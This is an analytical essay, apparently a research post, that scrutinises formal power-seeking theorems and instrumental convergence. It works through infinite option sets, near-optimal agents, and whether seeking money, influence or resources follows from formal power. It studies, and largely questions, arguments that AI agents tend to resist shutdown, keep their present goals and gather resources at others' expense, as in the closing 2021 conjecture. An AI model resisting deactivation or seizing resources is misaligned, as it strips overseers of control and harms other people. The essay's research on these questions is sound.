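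Comparing suprema instead always gives an answer, but it can rate two sets of options as equal when one is better. Suppose the agent could also press a button that wins for certain. The button and the list both have a supremum of 1, so they tie. Yet an agent that wants to win should press the button, because every number on the list gives it a lower chance of winning.

### Options that some goal ranks first

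Turner's footnote points to a more technical problem, which is how to define the non-dominated elements of an infinite set. Turner and colleagues call an option in a finite set non-dominated if, under some goal, it is strictly better than the best of the others. For example, if an agent can stay forever in either of two states, alternating between them is dominated, because its value always lies between the values of staying in each and so is never strictly the highest.

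Their proofs use the fact that, for every goal, at least one of the best options is non-dominated. Ignoring the dominated options never changes the maximum, so a copy of the smaller set needs to include only its non-dominated options. The proofs also use the fact that each non-dominated option is strictly best for some region of goals. It therefore has a positive probability of being best under any distribution that covers some range of rewards in every state, which is why a single extra non-dominated option can turn a weak tendency into a strict one.

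Both arguments depend on a gap between the best options and the rest. If the best option beats the second best by 1, changing every outcome's utility by less than 1/2 can't reverse their order. In an infinite set, there may be no second best, and other options may come arbitrarily close to the best.

For example, we can draw the lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle, where each corner guarantees one outcome. Suppose an agent can reach every lottery in a disc of radius 0.2 around the centre, where each outcome has probability 1/3. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, the best lottery lies on the edge of the disc. It gives them probabilities of about 0.475, 0.333 and 0.192, and its expected value is about 6.41.

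Without the edge, the agent can get as close to that value as it likes but can't reach it. The disc with its edge contains infinitely many more lotteries, but its supremum is no higher for any utility function.

There are at least two ways to extend the definition of "non-dominated" to the disc:

- *A lottery must beat the supremum of all the others.* No lottery in the disc qualifies, because every edge lottery has neighbours whose values come arbitrarily close to its own. Ignoring the dominated lotteries would leave nothing.
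- *A lottery must beat each of the others individually.* Every lottery on the edge qualifies, and ignoring the rest leaves the maximum unchanged. But if the disc has no edge, no lottery qualifies.

The second definition works better, but it loses the link with probability. If we replace the disc with a regular hexagon, and every direction of preference in the triangle is equally likely, each corner is best for one sixth of goals. With a regular polygon of 1,000 corners, each is best for 0.1%. On the disc, each edge lottery is best only for goals that point exactly towards it, which have probability zero. Removing one edge lottery or putting it back doesn't change the supremum for any goal.

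Tarsney's finite trees avoid this difficulty because they produce only polygons and their higher-dimensional counterparts. But his argument that a whole region of goals favours an extra lottery outside the weaker set would also work for a disc that includes its edge. A strict result therefore doesn't require finitely many options, as long as the extra lottery is a positive distance from the weaker set.

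### A copy still gives a majority

The weaker result, that at least half of all variants favour the larger set or are indifferent, also survives. Suppose B contains a copy of A, and some goal u gives A the higher supremum. Let u′ be the variant that we get by swapping outcomes so that A changes places with its copy. Then

$$\sup_B(u') \;\geq\; \sup_A(u) \;>\; \sup_B(u) \;\geq\; \sup_A(u')$$

The first inequality holds because the copy is worth as much under u′ as A is under u, and the rest of B can't lower B's supremum. The second is our assumption. The third holds because A is worth as much under u′ as its copy is under u, and the copy is part of B. So if u favours A, u′ favours B.

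If there are finitely many outcomes, every goal has finitely many variants, and by this pairing at most half of them strictly favour A. The earlier bound of 1 in n + 1 for n separate copies holds for the same reason.

The agent's options only need to come arbitrarily close to the copy, even if the agent doesn't have the copied options. In the noisy shutdown choice, where a running machine aims for outcome 2 or outcome 3, a fixed chance of failure made the universal claim false. Suppose instead that the machine can make the chance of failure arbitrarily small, but never zero. The suprema for staying on are then the values of outcomes 2 and 3, so at most a third of the variants of any goal strictly favour shutdown.

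But suppose shutdown and one of the other outcomes are both worth 10, and the third is worth 0. The suprema tie, but the machine should still shut down to be sure of getting 10. So the inequality holds for suprema, but it predicts behaviour less reliably when the two sides tie.

### Infinitely many outcomes

Suppose there are infinitely many outcomes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One action lets the agent choose any multiple of ten, and another lets it choose any other number. A goal that gives one outcome the value 10 and all the others 0 has one variant for each outcome, so infinitely many variants favour each action.

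The set of variants favouring the first action is the same size, in the standard mathematical sense, as the set favouring the second, even though the second seems nine times larger. We can pair 10 with 1, 20 with 2, 30 with 3 and so on, skipping multiples of ten on the second side, so that every number on both sides has a partner. Multiplying the size of either set by 9 or by a million doesn't change it, so the definition of "most goals" holds in both directions for every factor n.

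Copies have the same problem, because two infinite sets can each seem to offer strictly more than the other. If we swap 1 with 4, 3 with 8, 5 with 12 and so on, the odd numbers become the multiples of four, so the even numbers contain a copy of the odd numbers with infinitely many numbers (2, 6, 10, ...) left over. If we instead swap 2 with 3, 4 with 7, 6 with 11 and so on, the odd numbers contain a copy of the even numbers, again with infinitely many (1, 5, 9, ...) left over.

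Turner and colleagues' pairing of variants proves a majority only when there are finitely many variants. If there are infinitely many, a matching in the other direction may also leave some variants unmatched.

Replacing counts with probabilities creates another difficulty. Tarsney requires all variants of a utility function to be equally likely. A goal with a single favourite among the numbered outcomes has infinitely many variants. If each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, so each must have probability zero, and their total is then zero too. A symmetric distribution therefore excludes such goals, although "bring about this one outcome" is among the simplest goals.

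We can still draw each outcome's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. That treats all the outcomes alike, but the result no longer depends on how many there are:

| Available outcomes | Average value of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.990 |
| n | n/(n+1) |
| Infinitely many | Supremum of 1, never attained |

The last row holds with probability 1. For any number below 1, some outcome will be worth more, but the chance that any outcome is worth exactly 1 is zero. So with probability 1, an infinite set's supremum is 1, which beats the maximum of every finite set and ties with the supremum of every other infinite set. The multiples of ten, for example, tie with all the other numbers. POWER averages the best values an agent can get, so it also ties infinite sets when all the outcomes are equally easy to reach.

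Tarsney can also restrict utilities to the range from 0 to 1 because he assumes finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many, utilities can grow without limit. If outcome n is worth 2ⁿ and a lottery gives it probability 1/2ⁿ, each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Expected utility can't rank lotteries like this against each other.

### How to guarantee a best option

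An endless episode can leave an agent without a best plan even if it has only two actions. Suppose a machine can keep running or shut down at each step, and its goal assigns a score of 1−1/n to shutting down at step n and 0 to never shutting down. Waiting one more step before shutting down always gives a higher score, but a machine that always waits gets the lowest score. With a fixed horizon, the best plan is to shut down on the last step, which comes later as the horizon grows.

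Mathematicians often use compactness to exclude such cases. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edge, and a continuous function always attains a maximum on a compact set. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can make any set of lotteries compact by adding its missing edge. This doesn't change any supremum, but it adds options the agent doesn't have, such as a guaranteed win in the example with options worth 1−1/n.

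The idea also applies to endless histories. If there are finitely many actions and observations, the set of all histories is compact when we treat two histories as close if they agree for a long time. A goal is continuous if events in the distant future matter less and less. The machine's goal isn't continuous, because a history in which it shuts down at step 1,000,000 and one in which it never shuts down agree for almost a million steps but differ in value by almost 1.

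Discounted rewards do meet the condition. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a paper on AIXI, defines the optimal value as a supremum and counts a policy as optimal only if it attains that value. The paper assumes that the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy exists in every environment the paper considers.

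An optimal policy can exist even when there are infinitely many states. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) uses a computer proof assistant to verify standard theorems from Martin Puterman's textbook. One of these applies when rewards are bounded, the discount rate is below 1 and the set of states is countable, even if infinite. If each state also has finitely many available actions, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal. The paper also proves that if any policy is optimal, even one that randomises or depends on past events, then some policy of this simpler kind is too.

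But proving that a best option exists doesn't show which side of a choice is better under most goals. Compactness doesn't help much with this, because relabelling can destroy continuity. Suppose the outcomes are a robot's possible final positions on a ten-metre track. A continuous goal assigns almost equal values to neighbouring positions. If we swap the values of two distant points, each usually has a value quite different from its neighbours', and the goal is no longer continuous.

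Even if we allow only continuous relabellings, they can still stretch and shrink parts of the track. Suppose one action limits the robot to the first metre and another to the remaining nine. A relabelling can reverse the track while stretching the first metre over the other nine and squeezing those nine into the first. Each part then contains a copy of the other, so the difference in length has no effect.

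If relabellings must also preserve length, only two remain, one that changes nothing and one that reverses the whole track. The longer part contains a copy of the shorter part, but each goal has at most two variants. The theorem therefore guarantees only that at least half of them weakly favour the longer part, not the nine tenths one might expect from its length.

### Settling for nearly the best

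An agent could also accept any option within a small distance ε of the supremum. Such an option always exists if the supremum is finite. In the example of options worth 1−1/n, an agent with ε = 0.01 can choose any n from 100 upwards.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified a general result of this kind for discounted rewards. Even if some states offer infinitely many actions, for every ε above zero there is a fixed rule for choosing actions that comes within ε of the optimal value from every starting state. To construct it, choose an action in each state that loses at most (1−γ)ε on that step, where γ is the discount rate. The discounted losses then add up to at most

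$$(1-\gamma)\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \varepsilon$$

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can afford to lose 0.01 on every step.

The same tolerance lets us cut off an infinite horizon. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses an effective horizon, the point after which the remaining rewards can contribute at most ε/2 to the total value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value is scaled to the same range, an agent with ε = 0.02 needs to look 44 steps ahead when γ = 0.9 and 459 when γ = 0.99.

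Near-optimal policies can also be easier to compute. The paper shows that if an agent knows its environment, and both the environment and the discount function are computable, an ordinary program can find a near-optimal policy. For an exactly optimal policy, it shows only that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, possibly with no sign that they have settled. For AIXI, which has to learn its environment, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves this weaker kind of computability even for near-optimal policies. So there are good reasons to study near-optimal agents apart from any difficulty with infinite sets.

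The cost is that more choices become unpredictable. In the webcam example, 16 histories are possible after survival and one after death. Suppose their utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent accepts any history within ε of the best:

| ε | Accepts only survival | Accepts either | Accepts only death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 0.01 | 93.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
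| 0.1 | 84.1% | 14.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 55.9% | Less than 0.001% |

As ε grows, fewer goals determine the choice, but a larger proportion of the goals that determine it favour survival. To predict what agents with the other goals do, we would need to know how they choose among acceptable options.

Turner noted that he could relax his earlier theorems to cover agents within ε of optimal, but that ε might have to be extremely small. It must be smaller than the gap between the two sides, which can be arbitrarily small depending on the goal. With two infinite sets of independent uniform utilities, the gap is zero with probability 1, so reducing ε never determines which side the agent chooses.

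### Dividing the outcomes into cells

The third repair is to replace an infinite set with a finite grid and treat each cell as one outcome. This restores every counting argument, but the answer depends on which grid is chosen.

Suppose a robot can turn into either of two corridors and stop anywhere along it. A modeller divides the first corridor into 10 cells and the second into 100. If all the cells have different values, the best one is in the second corridor in 100 of every 110 variants, so the odds favour the second corridor by 10 to 1. The odds are the same whether the corridors are equally long or the first is a thousand times longer. If the modeller instead divides the first corridor into 100 cells and the second into 10, the odds are reversed.

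Using smaller and smaller cells doesn't necessarily remove the arbitrariness. Increasing k makes both grids as fine as we like, whether they have k and 10k cells or k and k² cells. With k and 10k cells, the odds stay at 1 to 10. With k and k² cells, the share of variants that favour the second corridor approaches 100%.

One natural solution is to use cells of the same size on both sides. On the ten-metre track, ten-centimetre cells give 10 outcomes in the first metre and 90 in the rest, while one-centimetre cells give 100 and 900. In both cases, the best outcome lies in the longer part in 90% of variants, because the cell size cancels out. Length-preserving relabellings couldn't guarantee this figure.

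This works if agents distinguish positions equally finely everywhere on the track. But an agent might care about every centimetre near its charging station and hardly at all about the rest. Many choices also have no common unit. For example, nobody knows how to compare the difference between two ways of being in storage with the difference between two ways of running a factory. Choosing a grid for such cases requires an assumption about what agents care about.

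### Does a finite mind solve the problem?

Turner defended the restriction to finite sets by arguing that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes, and can plan only over a finite horizon with finitely many actions. He called this "just one consideration".

Missing maxima are not a problem for digital systems, because a computer compares finitely many stored values, and one of them is the largest. No real machine can choose from an endless list of ever-better options, because it would eventually run out of memory to store the next value.

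Requiring a finite set doesn't determine which finite set to count. Many computers store numbers in a standard 32-bit format whose values are closer together near zero. It has about 1.07 billion values from 0 up to but not including 1, and about 8.4 million from 1 up to but not including 2. Suppose a robot records its position on a two-metre track in this format, and each stored value counts as a separate outcome. The best position is then in the first metre in 127 of every 128 variants of its goal, although the second metre is just as long. The uneven spacing is a real feature of the machine, but few designers would give the robot a goal that depended on it.

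A finite mind can also reason about infinitely many options without listing them. For example, you can use calculus to find that x(1−x) is largest when x = 1/2. A robot could use a similar formula to calculate how hard to push, and then we couldn't count the outcomes it had considered.

Even when the set is finite, a real planner may examine only a small part of it. In the 50-step webcam episode, about 3.2 × 10²⁹ histories are available after the agent flips pixel 2. Checking them all at a billion histories per second would take about 10 trillion years. A practical planner therefore has to search selectively, and its goal may guide the search. Swapping the goal's values would then change which histories the planner examines. The argument from copies doesn't allow for this, because it compares the same two sets under every variant. The theorem about maxima therefore applies to all the available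 options, even though a real planner can choose only from those it finds.

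## Does seeking money or social influence follow from formal power?

The counting theorems compare sets of outcomes, and neither money nor social influence appears in them. Turner wrote in his 2021 post that the theorems "don't necessarily show that gaining social influence or money is convergently instrumental". He thought such resources are "downstream of formal-power" and that people would eventually understand them in those terms, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

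A proof that seeking money or social influence follows from formal power would need premises about what the resource lets an agent do, what the agent gives up to get it, and what the agent wants. These premises are easy to accept if the agent can pick up money while giving up almost nothing, but harder to accept if getting the resource takes time, might fail, or depends on how other people react.

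### What "downstream" could mean

Turner didn't explain the word. He may have been defining a resource as something that widens the range of outcomes you can bring about. Resources then add to formal power by definition, but you still have to check whether money is a resource in a given case. Banknotes, for example, would add few options on a desert island. We also learn little from usefulness that follows from a definition, which Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, compares to the usefulness of free birthday candles.

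Turner may instead have meant that getting money usually increases an agent's formal power. That is a claim about the world, and you could test it in a small model by calculating POWER with and without the money. The metaphor would then be backwards, since causes are upstream of their effects. We also couldn't infer from the claim what most agents do. In the college example, trade school has more POWER, but going straight to college is better for most goals.

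Or he may have been predicting that a later theorem will derive the usefulness of money from results about formal power. This reading best fits his remark about what people will eventually understand. But a prediction about future mathematics is not evidence that getting rich serves most goals.

### The missing premises

To apply the argument from copies to a choice between getting a resource and doing something else, one has to show that:

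- having the resource opens up a set of outcomes that contains a copy of the set the agent gives up;
- getting the resource doesn't cost the agent too many other options or expose it to too much risk;
- the agent's goal distinguishes between outcomes that the resource can affect.

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably pursue, which makes it easy to overlook the time and effort needed to get a resource. Gallow separates the two using himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and who would only be delayed by stopping to gather resources.

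Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent agent much less. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about its desires. That is only partly right. How much an agent minds losing an hour depends on its desires, but how many hours a task takes and how likely it is to fail also depend on its ability. A more capable agent could well need less time and fail less often, whatever it wants.

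Thorstad also points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An expected-utility maximiser can have such concerns too, since its utility function can treat "owns a boat" and "owns a boat bought with stolen money" as different outcomes and rank the second very low. To show that most goals favour the robbery, one would have to count whole outcomes, including the crime.

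An agent that wants some of a resource may not want more of it. Thorstad, for example, hopes to be paid every month but has no wish to rule the world. A theorem about getting some money applies to getting more only if its premises hold for each further amount, and they can stop holding when extra money no longer opens up outcomes that the agent cares about.

### Free money, earned money and the risk of ruin

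Suppose a machine can spend a free afternoon watching clouds or listening to the radio. With some money, it could instead buy one of four things.

Suppose first that someone offers the agent the money for free. It can still watch clouds or listen to the radio, and it gains four more options. If its goal assigns the same value to watching clouds with or without the money, accepting can't make it worse off, so every goal of this kind weakly favours accepting. If all six outcomes have different values, two thirds of the goal's variants strictly favour accepting and the rest are indifferent.

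If the machine instead has to work all afternoon for the money, it gives up two outcomes and gets four in return. The four contain two separate copies of the two, so at least two thirds of the variants of any goal weakly favour working. If the goal gives each of the six outcomes a different value, exactly two thirds of its variants strictly favour working. Under the remaining third, free money made no difference, but taking the afternoon off is strictly better than earning the money.

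This majority depends on how the modeller describes the afternoon off. If the modeller splits watching clouds into three outcomes, one for each hill, and listening to the radio into three, one for each station, there are six leisure outcomes and four purchases. With ten different values, 60% of the variants favour leisure. The facts about the afternoon haven't changed, so the modeller needs a reason to think that the machine's goal distinguishes the hills and stations as finely as the purchases.

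Next, go back to two leisure outcomes, and suppose that with probability r the machine breaks down at work and gets nothing. Let L be the value of its better leisure outcome, M the value of its best purchase and R the value of ruin. The machine works if

$$(1-r)M + rR > L$$

When M is greater than R, the machine will accept a risk of ruin r only if r is below (M−L)/(M−R). If the best purchase is worth M = 10, leisure L = 8 and ruin R = 0, it will accept any risk below 20%.

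Suppose the values of all seven outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that the machine works is then

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{8r}{15} + \frac{r^2}{5}$$

This treats ruin like any other outcome, so it is the best outcome under some goals. If ruin instead has value 0 under every goal, the chance of working falls to (2/3)(1−r)².

| Risk of ruin, r | Chance of working, ruin like any other outcome | Chance of working, ruin always worth 0 |
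|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 61.5% | 54.0% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 16.7% |

Working is better under most goals only while the risk stays below about 36% in the first case and about 13% in the second. So someone who thinks ruin is the worst outcome under nearly all goals should expect agents to be much more cautious about acquiring resources.

As in the noisy shutdown choice, with even a tiny risk the majority no longer holds for every goal. Any goal that strictly favours working when there is no risk still favours it when the risk is small enough. We can also conclude that most goals favour working when the risk is low, but only for a stated distribution of goals.

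### Influence depends on how people respond

Turner's model can include other people, but only as part of the environment's fixed rule for what the agent will observe. Whether influence adds to formal power depends on how people react under that rule.

Suppose a town council has to choose between two sites for a library, and an adviser recommends one of them. If the council follows the advice nine times in ten, the adviser can give either site a 90% chance. If the council does the opposite nine times in ten, the adviser can do the same by recommending the other site. If the council ignores the advice and tosses a coin, the adviser has no influence, even if the councillors listen respectfully. Formal power therefore depends on whether the adviser can predictably change what the council does, and it doesn't require the council's trust.

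Social influence in the ordinary sense is different from formal power. A popular mayor may have many devoted supporters who would all desert her if she did anything except build the bridge she promised. She has plenty of social influence but few outcomes to choose from. An unknown official who approves planning applications may have more outcomes to choose from than she does.

Trying to gain influence can also change how other people behave. Gallow notes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition, which may damage your relationships, and that more options take more effort to think through. Tarsney adds that in a world with many powerful agents, pursuing power usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive outcomes, such as a quiet private life. For agents that care about these things, influence is more like earned money than free money, because they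 have to give something up to get it, and how much they give up depends on how other people react.

The simplest form of the counting argument assumes deterministic observations, so it seldom applies to social influence, because people are rarely that predictable. The case for seeking money has a similar weakness, because money buys things only while other people accept it. The case for matter and energy is stronger, because a battery, for example, works regardless of what other people think of its owner.

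### A model with resources built in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares take a more direct approach by including resources in their model from the start. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, describes their work as being about strategies that are useful for most possible ends. Other authors cite the work under both 2015 and 2016 because MIRI announced it in November 2015, before a workshop in 2016.

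In the model, the universe consists of finitely many regions, each with finitely many possible states. At every step, the agent allocates resources to the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and it keeps whatever it doesn't allocate. An action changes the region's state, and it may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

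The main results concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point produces more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in that region, and its best overall strategy leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there, some optimal strategy gathers resources from the region. If the resources from the cheap lunch would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any resources from the region, every optimal strategy gathers some.

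The last theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. If Δ is the difference in value between the region's best and worst possible states, the agent will still gather resources there when using them elsewhere adds more than Δ to its utility. For example, an agent might get a utility of 100 from the other regions without these resources and 108 with them. If Δ is 5, every optimal strategy gathers resources from the region. If Δ is 10, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent does.

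The theorem guarantees only one action that produces new resources, so the agent might take very little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which the agent takes nearly everything. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (burned). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

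Here is a small case of our own making. Region A starts as 1, 1, 0, 0 and region B as 0, 0, 0, 0. Each 1 in region B is worth 3 to the agent. The best strategy depends on how much it values a 1 in region A:

| Value of a 1 in region A | Final 1s in A | Final 1s in B | What happens to region A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | The agent burns every bit |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | The agent burns every bit |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | The agent keeps the 1s and burns the 0s |
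| 4 | 4 | 1 | The agent turns every bit into a 1 |

In the second row, the agent burns all of region A, even though it cares about that region, because the energy is worth more in region B. In the last row, it burns three bits of region B, then uses two units of the energy to improve region A and one to turn the remaining bit of region B into a 1. The agent never leaves region A as it was, which is the main observation Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw from the Bit Universe.

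Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results unsurprising. He argues that an agent will use up something it doesn't care about, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without worrying about their welfare. The theorem about agents that do care describes a trade-off between regions, and philosophers already have many ways to limit such trade-offs. He adds that the designers presumably choose the weights, so they could give a region a high weight and make resources flow into it, as in the last row of the table.

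Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. A simple theorem can still be useful if it makes the required assumptions explicit, and the conclusions here depend heavily on those assumptions.

One assumption is that keeping spare resources has no downside and provokes no reaction, so having more never leaves the agent worse off. Another is that the agent can act in every region at once, so gathering resources in one region takes no time away from the others. Delay does no harm either, because only the final states matter. Gallow's milk-deliverer, who cares about speed, would fit the model only if the states recorded the time.

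The definition of a cheap lunch is also stricter than it sounds, because every step of the plan must return all the resources allocated to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Panels that leave the agent short of energy for even one step don't meet the definition, although a modeller could avoid this by making each step long enough for the panels to return the energy. As stated, the theorems don't cover an investment that temporarily leaves the agent with fewer resources.

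The model also leaves its users to decide what counts as a resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend the category to be very general, and they explain how to apply it to technology and to whatever an agent needs for space travel. But treating something as a resource assumes that having it adds available actions and never removes any. That assumption is reasonable for stored energy but doubtful for fame, which can make it impossible to go anywhere unnoticed.

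Computing power is awkward to represent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model because the agent stands outside its environment. A modeller could let the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires a certain resource, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". They also say that the model can handle other agents only if the agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions in regions that contain other agents. To represent social influence, a modeller would therefore have to supply a theory of how people respond, as in Turner's model.

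Finally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but they prove only a condition under which a given utility function creates that incentive. To show that most goals meet the condition, they would need to know how much goals typically depend on the region's state compared with what its resources could achieve elsewhere.

### Resources that help with anything

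Tarsney's argument from formal power to resources doesn't assume regions or cheap lunches. He suggests that more money, energy or computing power may raise an agent's chance of success at whatever it tries to do. If so, the resource expands the agent's options "in every direction", a condition he calls interiority. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would then strictly prefer to have the resource, and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

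But he says that assuming a generic resource helps with any end takes "quite a bit of idealization", so he claims only that his result gives some support to the idea that agents will seek resources.

The idealisation fails if there is anything the resource can't affect. Suppose a donor can influence whether a town builds a clinic or a library, but nobody can change the 30% chance of rain on opening day. The four outcomes are the combinations of building and weather. Without a donation, each building has a 50% chance. By donating, the donor can set the chance of a clinic anywhere between 20% and 80%. This keeps the original lottery available and adds many more, but the chance of rain is 30% in all of them.

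A donor who cares about the building strictly prefers to have the money, while one who cares only about the weather is indifferent. Since no goal gives an agent a reason to refuse the money, a random agent is still more likely to choose it. But it no longer follows that nearly every agent strictly prefers the money or would take some risk to get it. This weaker result is more realistic, because real resources always leave some things unaffected, but it still assumes that the money is free.

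Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions. Such an agent might dislike pursuing power so much that it refuses even when power would help it. He accepts that no position would then be certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that an agent whose goals we know nothing about is as likely to enjoy pursuing power as to dislike it, so agents might still tend to favor more powerful positions.

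Seeking a resource plausibly follows from formal power when only the resource gives the agent further choices. In the example of free money, suppose the machine cares whether it took the money, so watching clouds with and without money are different outcomes. Accepting now leads to six outcomes and refusing to two. If the outcomes' values are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the machine accepts with probability 6/8, or 75%. Some goals now favour refusing, but most still favour accepting. That majority would disappear if refusing also led to six outcomes, as happened when Turner let goals depend on everything a dead agent pressed.

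### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow addresses this question without assuming anything about resources. He grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, would have desires and that they might be anything. He then draws Sia's desires at random and asks which choices they would make rational. If one of n options has a better than 1/n chance of being the rational choice, he counts it as convergent in a weak sense.

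Sia assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. Gallow's distribution over these numbers meets three conditions:

- Every possible world has the same expected value.
- The value of each world is as likely to be a given distance above the average as the same distance below it.
- Learning the value of one world tells you nothing about the value of any other.

He also assumes that a world includes the choice Sia made, so different acts never lead to the same world. He calls this a "grand world" decision and thinks it is the right model for real choices, because Sia may care about what she does as well as what she gets. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might prefer not to stop to gather resources.

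Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia, whose desires are random, is equally likely to prefer either one. If we flip every value to the other side of the average, so that a world 3 points above it is now 3 points below, her preference between the acts reverses. The flipped desires are as likely as the original ones, so each preference is equally likely. This holds even if one act brings her a fortune and the other leaves her with nothing. With no later choices to make, she takes the fortune half the time.

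With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow proves that if Sia has n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best (25% for three acts and 12.5% for four). No act can have more than a 50% chance, because it must beat every other act to be the best, and it has only a 50% chance of beating any one of them.

If the values are also normally distributed with the same spread, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world it might lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two. An uncertain act averages good worlds with bad ones, so its expected utility is less likely to be extreme, and an act needs an unusually high expected utility to beat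 several rivals. When an act with a certain outcome competes with two coin tosses, it is best about 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for each coin toss.

Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources would generally leave less to chance. He thinks that improving one's own mind or developing new technology has effects that are hard to predict, which would make Sia less likely to do either. One could reply, drawing on Tarsney's remarks about all-purpose resources, that resources make later plans more reliable. But the relevant measure applies to the whole plan, which may still leave more to chance if the attempt to get the resources is risky.

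The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them and become someone who will certainly choose a. Keeping her desires leaves two possible worlds, and changing them leaves one. If the values come from the same distribution, then two thirds of the time the best of the three worlds is one she gets by keeping her desires. The odds for staying on in the six-row table are the same, for the same reason.

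Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal needn't be failing to take the means to its ends. Gallow's result addresses the slightly different question of how Sia judges a future in which she has other desires. She judges it by her present desires, and in many simple cases it looks worse to her as a result.

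The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and their values come from the same distribution, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five prizes are still to come.

Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards having more choices later whether she is "resolute" or "sophisticated". A resolute Sia picks the best complete plan and sticks to it, while a sophisticated Sia predicts what she will want to do later and plans around it. The two can choose differently when somebody predicts Sia's behaviour. In one of Gallow's cases, a sophisticated Sia gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction, because she knows that learning it would make her act in a way that loses even more paperclips.

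Gallow shows that this bias need not favour survival or wealth. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play. Even with only two rounds, if the values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, she plays the first round about 64% of the time.

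Gallow concludes that random desires produce no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources. He says that for most of these there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. This modest claim allows for many other decisions in which she usually does. Suppose ten complete plans each lead to a certain outcome, and nine of them begin by getting money. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, as Gallow proved for individual acts. But if the values of the outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia gets the money first nine times in ten.

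Gallow and Turner agree on the mathematics. Both find that random goals favour acts that leave more options, but whether getting money is such an act depends on the decision. Bostrom claimed that resources are useful in "a wide range of situations". To test that claim, we would need to know which decisions capable agents are likely to face, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to them.

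Gallow's distribution over desires is also open to question. For example, it excludes a population in which most goals are easy to satisfy, because values would then cluster near the top instead of spreading evenly around the average. When readers of a draft objected to his results, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and asked what they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who argues from complete ignorance about an agent's goals. When asked how the biases would balance out in one particular decision, he said he had no idea which would be stronger.

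## Does seeking power mean taking it from people?

Even if most goals favour getting resources, other people don't have to lose anything as a result. A machine could get more electricity by building solar panels in a desert that nobody uses, or by cutting off a town's supply. Turner and colleagues conjectured that farsighted agents would tend to gain at the expense of others, but they did not prove it.

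### The 2021 conjecture

In the closing discussion of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues consider an intelligent agent that maximises its long-run average reward. Its designers might hope to deactivate it if it misbehaved, but the results suggest that such agents would generally prevent this if they physically could. Extrapolating from this, the paper conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

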